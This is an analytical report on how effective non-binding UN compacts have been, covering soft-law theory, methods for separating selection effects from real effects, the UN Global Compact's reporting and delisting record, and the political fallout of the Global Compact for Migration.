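# Track Record of Non-Binding UN Compacts and What It Predicts for AI Governance

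## What a non-binding UN compact is and how its effect is measured

A non-binding UN compact is a written set of commitments that governments or companies make under UN auspices without any legal duty to keep them. Since the early 1990s the UN has used such compacts for driftnet fishing, corporate conduct, migration, refugees, bank lending and digital technology. Lawyers call these texts soft law, and call treaties, which are legally binding, hard law.

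Much of what frontier AI companies (the developers of the most capable general-purpose models) have promised about safety is also soft law. Those promises date from 2023, so their record is short. The UN's record is longer and includes promises that changed nothing and one that became law in several countries. It needs careful interpretation because the governments and companies that sign a promise are often the ones that would have behaved well anyway.

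### What makes a text non-binding

A treaty and a non-binding agreement can look the same on paper, down to the numbered articles and signatures. The difference is whether the participants intended to bind themselves. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of jurists that prepares drafts on international law, took up the question in 2023 and provisionally adopted a definition at its 2026 session. Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* reproduces it: a written agreement between states or international organisations that "as such" creates no rights or obligations, and has no other binding effect, under international law. According to the Commission's rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, a single obligation makes the whole text a treaty. But the states behind two codes of conduct against piracy declared them non-binding except for one clause each, and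 Forteau has said he will deal with such hybrids in his commentary.

The simplest way to show that an agreement is not meant to be binding is to say so in its text. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, called such a sentence "normally sufficient" when he presented the draft on behalf of the committee that wrote it. Other provisions may contradict the sentence, though, and an agreement's title proves little. In 2017, the International Court of Justice treated a memorandum of understanding between Kenya and Somalia as a treaty. The Commission left private parties out of its definition, so national law, such as contract or consumer protection law, determines whether a company's public promise binds the company.

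A government that breaks a soft-law commitment incurs no responsibility under international law, and no court can hear a complaint about the breach (Bast, Wessels and Farahat, 2022, *The dynamic relationship between the Global Compact for Migration and Human Rights*). If the text repeats a treaty duty, the treaty still binds the government. Judges may use a soft-law text to interpret a binding rule on the same subject. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, compare this with US congressional committee reports, which are not law but which courts routinely consult to interpret statutes. Soft law can also become binding through "hardening", when a legislature copies the text into a statute or a buyer copies it into a contract.

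### Why governments and companies choose such texts

Governments often negotiate agreements and then declare them unenforceable, which large firms rarely do with important deals. Guzman and Meyer explain this partly by the harm that breaches cause. A state that breaks a treaty may suffer retaliation and a loss of trust, but unlike damages in a commercial dispute, these losses do not compensate the injured party. Governments that expect some breaches may therefore prefer a non-binding text, under which breaches are more frequent but do less harm. Governments may also be unsure about the rule itself. If a non-binding rule no longer works well, a government can abandon it, and so press the others to revise it, with less harm to itself than if it broke a treaty.

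*Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) collects the arguments of soft law's defenders, who hold that it is easier and cheaper to negotiate and infringes less on sovereignty. It is also open to companies, city officials and campaign groups, which cannot ordinarily sign treaties. Governments can often skip parliamentary approval. Because leaving has few consequences, a compact can attract members that would refuse a treaty on the same subject. Several governments told the International Law Commission that the main value of these agreements is their flexibility and informality.

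In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave the best-known account of when soft law is the better choice. They compare legal texts on obligation (whether the text binds), precision (how exactly it specifies the parties' conduct) and delegation (how far the parties let an outside body interpret and enforce it). The hardest law is high on all three, and a text becomes softer as it drops on any of them. As Shaffer and Pollack summarise the argument, states do best with hard law where the gains from cooperation are large and cheating is tempting and harmful to the others. Soft law suits negotiations with many parties, uncertain facts, difficult ratification at home, a politically charged subject or unequal gains. Abbott and Snidal accept that soft law can be a "way station" towards hard law, but they think it is often preferable in its own right.

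Guzman and Meyer object to the wider use of the word "soft" because it mixes legality with other features of design. Their view and the wider one are compatible if "soft" refers only to the missing obligation. UN compacts all lack obligation, but they differ a great deal in precision and delegation. A ban on one kind of fishing net from a fixed date is much more precise than a promise to respect human rights. Some compacts have an outside reviewer, while others rely on what the signatories choose to report.

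### Compliance, effectiveness and influence

Compliance means that a signatory does what the text asks. Effectiveness means that the commitment changed the signatory's conduct from what it would otherwise have been. Either can occur without the other. For example, a government that promises to cut pollution by 30 percent but cuts it by only 20 has failed to comply, but the promise was effective if the government would otherwise have cut nothing. Influence covers indirect effects, such as laws, court rulings, contracts or funding rules that draw on the text, sometimes in places where nobody signed it.

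In a hypothetical compact, clothing companies promise to publish a yearly safety inspection of their factories. Five years later, 80 percent of signatories publish one, compared with 45 percent of other companies. The compliance rate is 80 percent, and signatories lead by 35 points. But before the compact existed, 70 percent of the future signatories already published inspections, compared with 40 percent of the others. Signatories therefore gained 10 points while the others gained 5. If signatories would also have gained 5 points without the compact, its effect is the remaining 5 points, a seventh of the 35-point gap. The other 30 points are a selection effect, a difference that existed before anyone signed and that can be mistaken for the effect of signing.

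This before-and-after comparison with non-signatories is the most common remedy for selection, but it works only if signatories would otherwise have changed at the same rate as non-signatories. Suppose a new chief executive orders factory inspections and joins the compact in the same month. Her company's record will then improve faster than its rivals' after signing, even though the inspections caused the improvement.

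In matching, the researcher pairs each signatory with a non-signatory of similar size, industry, country and past conduct, and compares only within the pairs. Suppose 80 percent of the clothing compact's signatories are large companies, compared with 20 percent of non-signatories. Among large companies, 90 percent of signatories and 85 percent of non-signatories publish inspections. Among small ones, the figures are 40 and 35 percent. The gap is 5 points in each group, so company size accounts for the other 30 points of the overall 35-point gap. Matching works only on recorded traits, which don't include a management's good intentions.

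An instrumental variable is an outside factor that makes some companies more likely to sign and affects their conduct in no other way. For example, the compact's secretariat might open recruiting offices in half of all cities, chosen by lottery. Suppose 40 percent of companies sign and 56 percent publish inspections in cities with an office, compared with 20 percent and 55 percent elsewhere. Because the lottery makes the two groups of cities alike on average, the extra 1 point of publishing can be attributed to the extra 20 points of signing. Dividing 1 by 0.20 gives an estimated effect of 5 percentage points among companies that signed because of the office. This reasoning fails if the office staff also advise companies that never sign. Real instruments are rarely as reliable as a lottery, and detecting a one-point difference requires data on a great many companies.

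Comparing signatories with non-signatories can understate a compact's effect if the compact also influences non-signatories. Suppose the compact leads a government to write the inspection into its purchasing rules, and those rules account for 3 of the 5 points gained by non-signatories. The background trend was then only 2 points and the compact's effect on its signatories was 8, but the comparison subtracts all 5 points. A text with wide influence can therefore look weaker in such a study than a text with none.

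Sometimes almost every state has adopted the text, which leaves no comparison group. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, suggest comparing against either conditions on the day of signing or a continuation of the earlier trend. They call both substitutes crude, but for several UN compacts nothing better is available.

### Penalties or norms

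Scholars already disagreed about whether promises can work without enforcement when Downs and colleagues wrote. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) recounts that realists, who explain what states do by their power, had long kept the subject at the margin of political science. Scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes and Oran Young then reported that states mostly keep their agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. They argued that states usually fall short because of vague wording, lack of capacity, or economic or social upheaval. They proposed better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each state is doing. They also thought punishment was clumsy, since a state that retaliates by breaking the same agreement hurts the members who kept it.

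Downs and colleagues accepted that states mostly comply with their agreements, but disputed what this implied. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts. She finds equally few in the district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras there may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their agreements, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that an agreement required little. It doesn't measure what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

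In their model, two states each have tariffs of 100 percent, and each would gain most if the other cut its tariffs while its own stayed high. If one cheats, the other restores its tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the threatened punishment has to last longer. A 5 percent cut needs a punishment of two periods. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent.

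The model does not require a court or a treaty body. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective penalties are decentralised, and their examples include US laws that back fishery agreements with unilateral action. A non-binding text can therefore be backed by a penalty if some powerful party is willing to impose one.

The history that Downs and colleagues cite mostly fits their argument. SALT II, a 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, is a good test because the United States never ratified it. Guzman and Meyer note that both sides still kept to its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did. But this is weak evidence that unenforced promises restrain states, because by the count of Downs and colleagues the terms allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties fit their argument less well, since they made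 deep cuts to missiles and conventional forces in Europe with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede this, but add that the Soviet collapse makes it hard to know what would have happened without those treaties.

The rival view in the present debate emphasizes norms. It holds that governments work out what they want partly by arguing with one another, and that a shared text gives them something to argue from. Farahat and Bast, in *A global view on the Global Compact for Migration*, describe how governments report regularly on a common standard, which becomes the basis for judging policy. A government that falls short has to justify itself, which does it some political damage even when no sanction follows. They argue that this works only if the review is regular, an international body runs it, the assessor is independent, and civil society takes part. When left to report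 on themselves, governments describe their performance too favorably and pick the topics on which they do well.

Both camps want monitoring but disagree about what must happen once it finds a breach. Chayes and Chayes argue that likely discovery is itself a deterrent, because it reduces the expected gain from cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that discovery matters only through the reaction it provokes, and that this reaction is a form of enforcement. Reputation doesn't fit neatly into either position. Guzman and Meyer treat its loss as a penalty, one that is smaller for breaking a compact than for breaking a treaty.

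Advocates of soft law argue that states are willing to promise more when they don't fear enforcement, while the penalties theory implies that the extra ambition will stay on paper. The penalties and norms theories both predict that signatories will keep promises that are easy to keep, so the useful evidence comes from periods when keeping them costs money or market share. If signatories then revert to their earlier conduct wherever nobody can punish them, that supports the penalties theory, whereas if habits formed under review persist, that supports the norms theory.

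### The eight cases

The cases are seven UN instruments and, for comparison, the safety promises of frontier AI companies.

| Case | Year | Who signs or adopts it | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN moratorium on driftnet fishing | 1991 | UN member states, by General Assembly resolution | End fishing with large driftnets on the high seas by the end of 1992 |
| UN Global Compact (for business) | 2000 | Companies and other organisations | Follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption; report on progress |
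| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | 2011 | Nobody signs; the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them | States protect people from abuse by companies; companies look for and remedy harm they cause |
| Global Compact for Migration | 2018 | States | Pursue 23 objectives on migration and review progress every four years |
| Global Compact on Refugees | 2018 | States | Share the cost and work of protecting refugees more evenly |
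| Net-Zero Banking Alliance | 2021 | Banks | Align lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050 |
| Global Digital Compact | 2024 | States | Narrow digital divides; set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| Voluntary safety commitments by frontier AI companies | 2023 onwards | AI companies, often at the invitation of governments | Test the most capable models for severe risks and publish policies for handling them |

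The table includes these eight cases because their outcomes range from no visible change to near-complete success. Their success rate would therefore reflect how they were selected, and can't be used to estimate the odds for the next compact. Readers can still compare mechanisms, for example by checking whether a penalty, a paying customer or an independent reviewer was present where conduct changed and absent where it did not. This comparison is loose, because a bank and a fishing fleet differ in many ways besides the text that applied to each.

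## The UN Global Compact for business

In January 1999, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan asked business leaders at the World Economic Forum in Davos to adopt a set of core values on human rights, labour standards and the environment. The UN Global Compact grew out of that speech and began work in July 2000. It now has more than 20,000 companies and 3,800 other organisations as members, according to its *Business application handbook*. Because most companies have never joined, researchers can compare members with non-members, which is seldom possible for a compact that almost every state has adopted.

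Annan told his audience that they could promote these values by pressing governments to give the UN more money and authority, or by acting directly in their own companies. In return, he offered UN agencies' help in applying the values and the UN's help in making the political case for open markets. *United Nations corporate partnerships* (Fall and Zahran, 2010), a review for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, reproduces the speech and the principles that followed from it.

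| Area | What the principles ask of companies | UN text behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Respect human rights (1); avoid complicity in abuses (2) | Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Labour | Accept unions and collective bargaining (3); help end forced labour (4), child labour (5) and discrimination at work (6) | International Labour Organization's declaration on rights at work |
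| Environment | Take precautions (7); promote responsibility (8); spread cleaner technology (9) | Rio Declaration |
| Corruption | Work against corruption, including extortion and bribery (10, added in 2004) | UN Convention against Corruption |

The UN Global Compact's principles are loosely worded. Under Principle 8, companies should "undertake initiatives to promote greater environmental responsibility", and probably any large company could point to one. The Compact is near the soft end of all three scales that Abbott and Snidal use for legal texts. It creates no obligation, its principles set no targets or dates, and no outside body interprets or enforces them.

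### Why the founders chose a learning forum

Critics of the UN Global Compact wanted a binding code with performance criteria and independent monitors. John Ruggie, the political scientist who designed the Compact and later wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, answered in 2002 that its core was "a learning forum". In his account, quoted in Berliner and Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2014), companies would submit case studies of how they had applied the Compact's principles. The UN, unions, campaign groups and other companies would discuss the cases and agree on a broader definition of good practice than any of them could reach alone. An online information bank would then publish the definitions and the cases. Ruggie hoped that good practices would "drive out bad ones" through dialogue, transparency, advocacy and competition.

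In 2010 Georg Kell, the executive director, defended the low bar for entry, saying the office had set it on purpose so that companies with serious problems could join, learn from others and improve. A code with monitors would presumably have kept those companies away. Ruggie also thought that a network could respond to complex and fast-changing conditions better than the UN, governments or companies could alone, and he put great weight on the UN's name. Thrall recalls in *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints* that Ruggie compared the Compact with the Global Sullivan Principles, a similar project of American companies and some campaign groups. That project found little support outside the United States, which Ruggie blamed on its lack of the UN's social legitimacy.

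Monitoring was also difficult in practice. Thrall gives the example of Ford, a member, which reported in 2018 that it bought materials from more than 4,400 facilities in over 60 countries and had another 10,000 indirect suppliers. No UN office could inspect them all, but it could have checked a random sample of members each year or asked members to pay for an outside audit. According to Fall and Zahran, however, businesses were mostly unwilling to accept any kind of monitoring.

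The founders' theory can be tested. If companies fall short mainly because they lack knowledge or contact with better-behaved peers, members should improve even though nobody checks on them.

### Joining, paying and reporting

To join the UN Global Compact, a company sends the Secretary-General a letter in which its chief executive pledges to build the ten principles into the company's strategy, daily operations and culture, to promote the compact in public, and to report on progress every year. The application system now generates the letter, and the executive signs it on screen.

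Few companies are ineligible. The Compact's office turns away companies under UN sanctions, companies that the UN has barred as suppliers on ethical grounds, and makers of tobacco, landmines and cluster bombs. A poor record on labour or pollution does not disqualify a company. Fall and Zahran wanted the General Assembly to require checks against fixed entry criteria, and pointed to UNICEF, which had an outside firm screen about 100 potential corporate partners a year. Officials in the Secretary-General's office objected that such screening contradicted the basic idea of a voluntary association. The Compact's office replied that it already searched a global database for problems and asked its local networks, the national groups of members, whether they saw a reason to refuse an applicant.

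The fees are small for large companies. According to the UN Global Compact's *Our Finances* page, a company with revenue between $50 million and $250 million pays $2,500 a year. The fee rises in steps to $30,000 for a company with revenue above $30 billion, which is at most one dollar per million of revenue. Smaller companies pay a local fee. The UN's regular budget contributes nothing to the Compact. According to the *Support Our Impact* page, company fees supply 60 percent of its revenue, and its yearly budget is $50 million. The office therefore loses income whenever it expels a paying member, though a company that has stopped reporting may well have stopped paying too.

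Members must file a yearly Communication on Progress. In 2026 it consisted of a standard statement of continued support from the chief executive, plus a questionnaire, a sustainability report, or both. Under the UN Global Compact's *COP-Richtlinie*, the German edition of the 2026 reporting policy, an uploaded report should cover topics related to the principles but need not mention the principles themselves. In the questionnaire, according to the UN Global Compact's *Communication on Progress 2026 Step-by-Step Submission Guide*, a company decides which environmental topics matter to its business, and if it picks none, it skips the detailed questions on water, biodiversity, air pollution and reuse of materials. It must enter a figure for a numerical question only if it marks the figure as known. The website publishes the submission on the company's profile, although companies that joined in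 the second half of 2025 could keep their first one private.

The UN does not verify any of this. Fall and Zahran drew a random sample of 58 reports and found that two thirds met all the formal requirements. Some reports that the website showed as complete were unsatisfactory, and some that it showed as incomplete were satisfactory. The office told them that it had no capacity to check the contents and relied on what it called social vetting, in which journalists, campaigners and the public would read the reports and challenge false claims. The local networks could have helped, but of those that answered the inspectors' survey, only 34 percent gave companies feedback on their reports and a quarter ran peer reviews. Spain's network did better, checking reports for clarity and completeness before they went online, but a company with a terrible safety record can still write a clear and complete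 report.

Berliner and Prakash cite an earlier survey of 40 large companies, which the Global Compact's own office publicised. The companies' reports focused on commitments and management systems and included less about performance, so a reader could easily finish one without learning whether the company's emissions had fallen.

### Delisting

The UN Global Compact regularly punishes members only for failing to report. In 2004 the consulting firm McKinsey recommended measures to protect the Compact's integrity, and the Compact's office introduced them after consulting members. The measures covered misuse of the Compact's name, failure to report, and allegations of "systematic or egregious" abuse of its principles.

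The penalty for not reporting became harsher over the next two decades. In October 2006 the office took 335 companies off its list of participants and marked them inactive for missing two yearly deadlines in a row (UN Global Compact, *Global Compact Delists 335 Companies*, 2006). Outright removal began in January 2008 with 394 companies, and the total had reached 630 by June. A company became "non-communicating" after one missed deadline and "inactive" after two, and was removed after a year of inactivity (UN Global Compact, *630 Companies Delisted as Part of Integrity Measures*, 2008). By October 2009 the count had passed 1,000 (Ecotextile News, *1,000 companies delisted by UN Global Compact since 2008*). Berliner and Prakash calculate that under these early rules a company could join, file nothing and stay for four years. A change in 2009 cut this to two, and the office expelled 657 companies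 in 2014 (Sustainable Brands, *UN Global Compact Expels 657 Companies in 2014*).

Members now file each year between 1 April and 31 July. On 1 August the website marks those that have not filed as non-communicating, and they have until 31 December to file late. On 1 January the office delists those that still have not filed. New members first file in the year after they join, so a company that joins in 2026, whether in January or December, and never reports remains a member until 1 January 2028.

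Many members of the UN Global Compact miss the July deadline. Its *Non-Communicating Participants* page listed 4,911 names on 24 August 2026, between a fifth and a quarter of the membership, and 4,715 ten days later. Its *Delisted Participants* page showed a total of 19,165 removals in May 2025 and 20,671 in June 2026, nearly as many as the Compact has participants today.

Besides companies expelled for not reporting, that total includes participants that asked to leave, merged, ceased to exist, moved under a parent company's membership or failed to pay, and some that were never companies. A delisted company can rejoin if it submits a valid report and a new letter from its chief executive explaining what went wrong, and undergoes a new review.

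The threat of removal seems to have made members report. Fall and Zahran give a reporting rate of 35 percent in 2002 and 40 percent in 2003, before the office had a reporting policy, and about 76 percent in 2008. Part of the rise comes from removing companies that never reported, which raises the rate among those that remain. The Compact had 4,619 business members in mid-2008, having just removed 630. Including those 630 lowers the 2008 rate to roughly two thirds, still far above 40 percent. Training and better guidance were introduced over the same years and may explain some of the difference.

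Under the UN Global Compact's 2024 *Integrity Measures Policy*, the office first discards complaints of misconduct that are plainly frivolous. For the rest, it asks the company to send written comments to the complainant and offers to help put things right. It can also pass the matter to a local network, a UN agency or its own board. If a company refuses to discuss the complaint within two months, the office may mark it as non-communicating, and delists it if the refusal lasts a year. Delisting for the misconduct itself is a last resort that requires consultation with the board and either an admission by the company or a finding of guilt by a court or similar body. The office also reserves the right to remove a company whose presence damages the Compact's reputation. While a complaint is open, it asks both sides to make no public statements.

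A member that pollutes a river and reports on time will therefore normally remain a member unless it admits the pollution or a court rules against it. Outsiders know little about how the complaints procedure has worked. The office told Fall and Zahran that it had received 73 complaints and taken 29 of them through dialogue. Some of the other complainants had not wanted dialogue, and some cases were unsuitable for it. The inspectors could not find out what the complaints alleged, how many the office had resolved or how many companies it had removed. The office did remove one group for a reason other than failing to report. According to the UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook*, it delisted the tobacco manufacturers on 15 October 2017, but this was because of the product they made, not how they had behaved.

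### The bluewashing charge

Campaign groups warned about the UN Global Compact's design before it had much of a record. They accused the UN of letting large companies associate themselves with its blue flag while doing nothing new, which they called bluewashing. Some blamed the International Chamber of Commerce, a global business lobby, which they said had helped design the compact and keep monitoring out of it. In 2007 Daniel Mittler of Greenpeace argued that the UN should write binding standards for companies and enforce them.

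Fall and Zahran could not confirm that members were using the UN's name in this way, but they agreed that the UN's reputation was at risk. Some interviewees asked why the UN singled out governments for betraying its values but gave companies the benefit of the doubt. The office refused to give the inspectors members' contact details, citing confidentiality and "client survey fatigue", so they never sent their planned surveys to companies and other participants.

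Kell replied to critics that membership shows only that a company is willing to work towards the principles. He said it certifies nothing and "does not imply perfection". Academic defenders, such as Andreas Rasche and his co-authors in 2013, argued that discussion gradually accustoms companies to new rules and so improves compliance. The UN Global Compact also supports a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures, including legal duties on companies to look for human rights and environmental harm. That answers the worry that voluntary promises exist to prevent legislation, at least as far as the office's own position goes.

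Kell's reply is weaker than it looks. The Compact's terms certify nothing, but Thrall argues that some campaigners and local groups are unlikely to know this. He says they see the UN's name and take it to mean that the UN approves of the company, or at least of its plans. If he is right, membership in effect certifies companies to these groups, whatever the Compact's office intends. Whether that is harmful depends on what companies do after they join.

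### Members compared with other companies

Most early evidence came from comparing members and non-members at a single point in time. Patrick Bernhagen and Neil Mitchell compared the world's 2,000 largest companies in 2010 and found members more likely to have a human rights policy and to appear on a list of the most sustainable corporations. Other researchers looked at the 100 largest companies on the Johannesburg stock exchange and found no difference in how members and non-members checked for human rights problems. The ratings company EcoVadis has published a comparison of its own scores in which members did better.

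None of these can show that joining made any company better. The companies that join may already have been better run or better documented, which is a selection effect. A rating that gives credit for written policies will also favour members, because the yearly report prompts them to write some. Berliner and Prakash found evidence of selection in the years before companies joined, when future members had more good marks than other companies. They also had more bad marks, which suggests that some joined to repair a damaged reputation.

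Berliner and Prakash therefore followed 2,950 listed American companies from 2000 to 2010. Of these, 42 had joined the Compact by the end of 2009. A commercial database rated each company every year on environmental and human rights "strengths" and "concerns". The study used nine strengths, such as having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, and eleven concerns, including hazardous waste, substantial emissions, regulatory trouble and labour controversies. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as costly to fix, with some justification. A company could earn the clean energy strength partly by acknowledging that climate change affected its operations, and earlier research had found that the environmental concerns tracked actual pollution while the strengths did not.

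In their main analysis, Berliner and Prakash compared the change in members' marks after joining with the change in other companies' marks over the same years. Members gained about 1.1 strengths (programmes and policies) and 0.5 concerns (serious problems) relative to the others. When each member was matched with five companies of similar size and profits, and then with five from the same sector, the effects shrank by a third to a half but stayed positive. Concerns did not fall in any version of the analysis, and in one version the gain in strengths disappeared while the gain in concerns remained, though it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

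Berliner and Prakash conclude that members shirk strategically, taking easy steps for appearances and leaving the expensive problems alone. There is good evidence that members left those problems alone, but weaker evidence that joining made them worse. Half a concern each among 42 companies comes to roughly 22 extra concerns. Some of those could reflect attention, since the database records a labour concern when a company has had a major recent controversy, and members may attract more controversies. Berliner and Prakash tested for extra scrutiny of members' concerns and found none, but that test could not control for each company's fixed traits. They also used an instrumental variable, predicting membership from how many companies in the same sector had joined. It gave effects three and a half times as large for strengths and five times as large for concerns. That result deserves little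 weight, because a scandal that hits a whole industry could both push its companies to join and add to their concerns. The sample is also narrow, because the American companies that joined were an unusual group. In 2009 North America supplied only 5 percent of participants, apparently because companies there feared lawsuits.

*Do Corporate Social Responsibility Engagements Lead to Real Environmental, Social, and Governance Impact?* (Li and Wu, 2020) counted harmful incidents at listed and privately owned companies worldwide between 2007 and 2015, using data from RepRisk, which screens news reports and regulators' documents for bad news about companies. Privately owned companies had significantly fewer incidents after joining the Compact, but listed companies did not. *Private companies more likely to embrace corporate responsibility* (Kosdrosky, 2017), a University of Michigan release on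 an earlier version of the work, reports that 6,420 companies joined and that incidents at private ones fell by 6.3 percent per month. That probably means monthly incidents were 6.3 percent lower than before, since a cut that compounded every month would halve them within a year.

Li and Wu attribute the gap to pressure from shareholders. Responsible conduct costs shareholders money, and the managers of a listed company have to justify this to them every quarter or so. Li gave the example of Patagonia, a privately owned clothing company whose head can decide to buy organic cotton and accept a lower margin. Listed companies with well-known consumer brands performed better than other listed companies, because their customers punish bad behaviour. Those that sold to other businesses had no such customers, and their promises were more often empty.

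Reported incidents are an imperfect measure of harm, and newspapers watch private companies less closely. Li and Wu found that media exposure, home country, the date of joining and differences in who chose to join could not explain the gap. It is harder to rule out that some owners signed as part of a clean-up they had already decided on.

Thrall thinks that both kinds of measure are unfair tests, because writing a policy is too easy and conditions in distant supplier factories are too hard to change in a few years. He chose a test of intermediate difficulty, whether a company publicly answers an accusation that few people have noticed. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign organisation, collects accusations from unions, local groups and others, asks the company for a reply, and publishes the reply or notes that none came. Answering carries a risk. In 2013 the Korean trading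 company Daewoo International acknowledged using Uzbek cotton, which campaigners linked to forced labour, and about two weeks later its shares were at their lowest in months. Answering can also lead to change. When the jeweller Tiffany replied in 2005 that its imports of Burmese stones were legal, campaigners seized on the answer, and two days later the company stopped importing them.

Thrall studied 1,515 such requests to companies on the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies. Members answered 88 percent of the time and non-members 67 percent. After he controlled for fixed differences between companies, the year, and traits such as size, members were still 14.6 percentage points more likely to answer (uncertainty range 5.2 to 24.0). He also looked at complaints that named at least four companies, so that he could compare members and non-members facing the same accuser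 and the same charge. Members were more than 20 percentage points more likely to answer. In one labour complaint, however, three of eight members replied, compared with six of ten non-members.

Thrall does not claim that joining caused the difference, and his measure counts a flat denial as an answer. His explanation is that the UN's name makes answering safer, because a member can present the accusation as a lapse by a company that is otherwise on the right course. Members often mentioned their UN tie even when it had no bearing on the complaint. This use of the UN's name to soften bad news is what critics mean by bluewashing. Thrall argues that the pattern is the opposite of bluewashing, since companies that wanted to hide poor conduct behind the UN would not speak up more, but a company could answer every letter politely while its suppliers carried on as before.

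### Where joining changed conduct

The firmest result concerns listed companies. Neither Berliner and Prakash nor Li and Wu found that listed members in general did less harm after joining, and the two studies used different databases, different countries and only partly overlapping years. All the companies Thrall studied were listed. Among listed companies, membership is associated with more public responses to accusations but no general decline in the conduct that provokes them.

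Members made changes that took little effort, or that others rewarded them for making or punished them for not making. They filed reports once the Global Compact office began to expel those that did not. They added policies and programmes that cost little, and they answered critics when the UN's name lowered the risk of doing so. Listed companies also improved where customers could punish a brand. Downs and colleagues would expect these results. Private companies fit their view less well, because their incidents fell even though nobody was ready to punish them. Either the learning forum works when owners are free to act on what they learn, or owners who had already decided to reform joined as part of that effort. The existing data cannot fully separate these explanations.

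Such comparisons may miss some of the UN Global Compact's influence on companies that never joined, because every supplier that registers on the UN's online marketplace has to commit to the ten principles. But UN procurement officials told Fall and Zahran that, on legal advice, they treated the principles as aspirations and did not enforce them. Improvement among non-members could not explain Berliner and Prakash's result, because concerns about members rose compared with both the members' own earlier record and other companies.

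The three data sets end in 2010, 2015 and 2018. Since then the office has tightened reporting deadlines, but its misconduct rules still apply only after a confession or a verdict. In September 2026 the UN Global Compact (2026) released an analysis of its European members. According to the headline, they are making tangible contributions to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, but "still lack operational actions" on the environmental goals.

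## The Global Compact for Migration

The Global Compact for Safe, Orderly and Regular Migration creates no legal obligations, but it caused governments more trouble than the UN Global Compact for business, also non-binding, which companies can join with little expense or controversy. States adopted the migration compact at a conference in Marrakesh on 10 and 11 December 2018, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December. The United States had withdrawn from the negotiations, Belgium's governing coalition broke up over whether to support the compact, and Brazil left and later rejoined as its presidents changed.

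### What states promised

The compact has 10 guiding principles, 23 objectives and 187 actions, according to Chetail's *The politics of soft law* (2023). Each objective contains one commitment and a list of actions that governments can choose from to help fulfil it.

The objectives vary widely in precision. Under Objective 13, states commit to detaining migrants only as a last resort, which a lawyer could test against a national statute. Objective 20 is to make it faster and cheaper for migrants to send money home. Objective 19, on helping migrants and diasporas contribute to development, is so broad that most governments could cite an existing policy that fits it. Chetail sees no order of priority among the 23 objectives, so a government can easily work on the ones it likes.

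The drafters tried to reassure governments worried about control of their borders by describing the compact as a "non-legally binding, cooperative framework" and making national sovereignty one of its guiding principles. Much of the firmest language restates rules that already bind states, such as the bans on arbitrary detention and collective expulsion.

Governments report on their progress voluntarily. Every four years they meet at the General Assembly for the International Migration Review Forum, where they discuss the results and agree on a "Progress Declaration". Chetail considers this an innovation because few soft-law texts come with any review. It still falls short of Farahat and Bast's conditions for an effective review. The forum is regular and civil society groups take part, but states run it themselves and no independent assessor examines their reports. The IOM, the UN's migration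 agency, has acknowledged that the reports follow no agreed framework and that nobody verifies them.

### The political cost of signing

The Trump administration pulled out of the negotiations in 2017, arguing that a global approach to migration was incompatible with US sovereignty. The remaining governments finished the text in July 2018, and Hungary rejected it within days. Austria, which then held the EU's rotating presidency, rejected it in October. Several other European governments turned against the compact in the weeks before the Marrakesh conference. Chetail describes a "virulent campaign" by the extreme right in many countries.

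In the General Assembly, 152 states voted for the compact and 5 against: the United States, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Israel. Another 12 abstained and 24 did not vote. Just over a week earlier, 164 countries had backed it in Marrakesh, according to Proto Thema (2018), a Greek newspaper. Nine of the EU's 28 members withheld their support. Switzerland abstained even though its ambassador had co-led the negotiations with Mexico's.

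Belgium voted for the compact, but its government suffered the most political damage from the dispute over it. Prime Minister Charles Michel had promised to support the text. The New Flemish Alliance, the largest party in his coalition, turned against it in the autumn and demanded that Belgium abstain. When Michel went to Marrakesh anyway, with parliament's backing, the party's ministers left the government. He led a minority cabinet for little more than a week and resigned on 18 December, the day before the General Assembly voted. The break may have had more to do with electoral pressure than with the compact itself. The Alliance had been losing voters to Vlaams Belang, a party further to the right, and a national election was due in May 2019.

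Slovakia had a smaller crisis. Its foreign minister, Miroslav Lajčák, had presided over the General Assembly while states negotiated the compact. He announced his resignation when the Slovak parliament rejected the compact, but later decided to stay in office.

Brazil voted for the compact in the last weeks of Michel Temer's presidency. Jair Bolsonaro took office on 1 January 2019 and withdrew Brazil within days, and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva brought it back in January 2023. US policy has also shifted between administrations. In 2021 the Biden administration announced that it supported the compact's "vision" and many of its objectives, a position Chetail describes as both inside and outside the compact. The second Trump administration rejected the compact again.

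The compact created no new legal duties for these governments, but many opponents objected to its message. It describes migration as a source of prosperity and innovation, and Hungary's government still said in 2022 that it could not accept migration as the best remedy for labour shortages. A UN document with that message is a convenient target for a party that campaigns against immigration, and it is hard to explain briefly to voters that the document isn't binding. The Global Compact on Refugees, which the Assembly approved the same month, met far less resistance.

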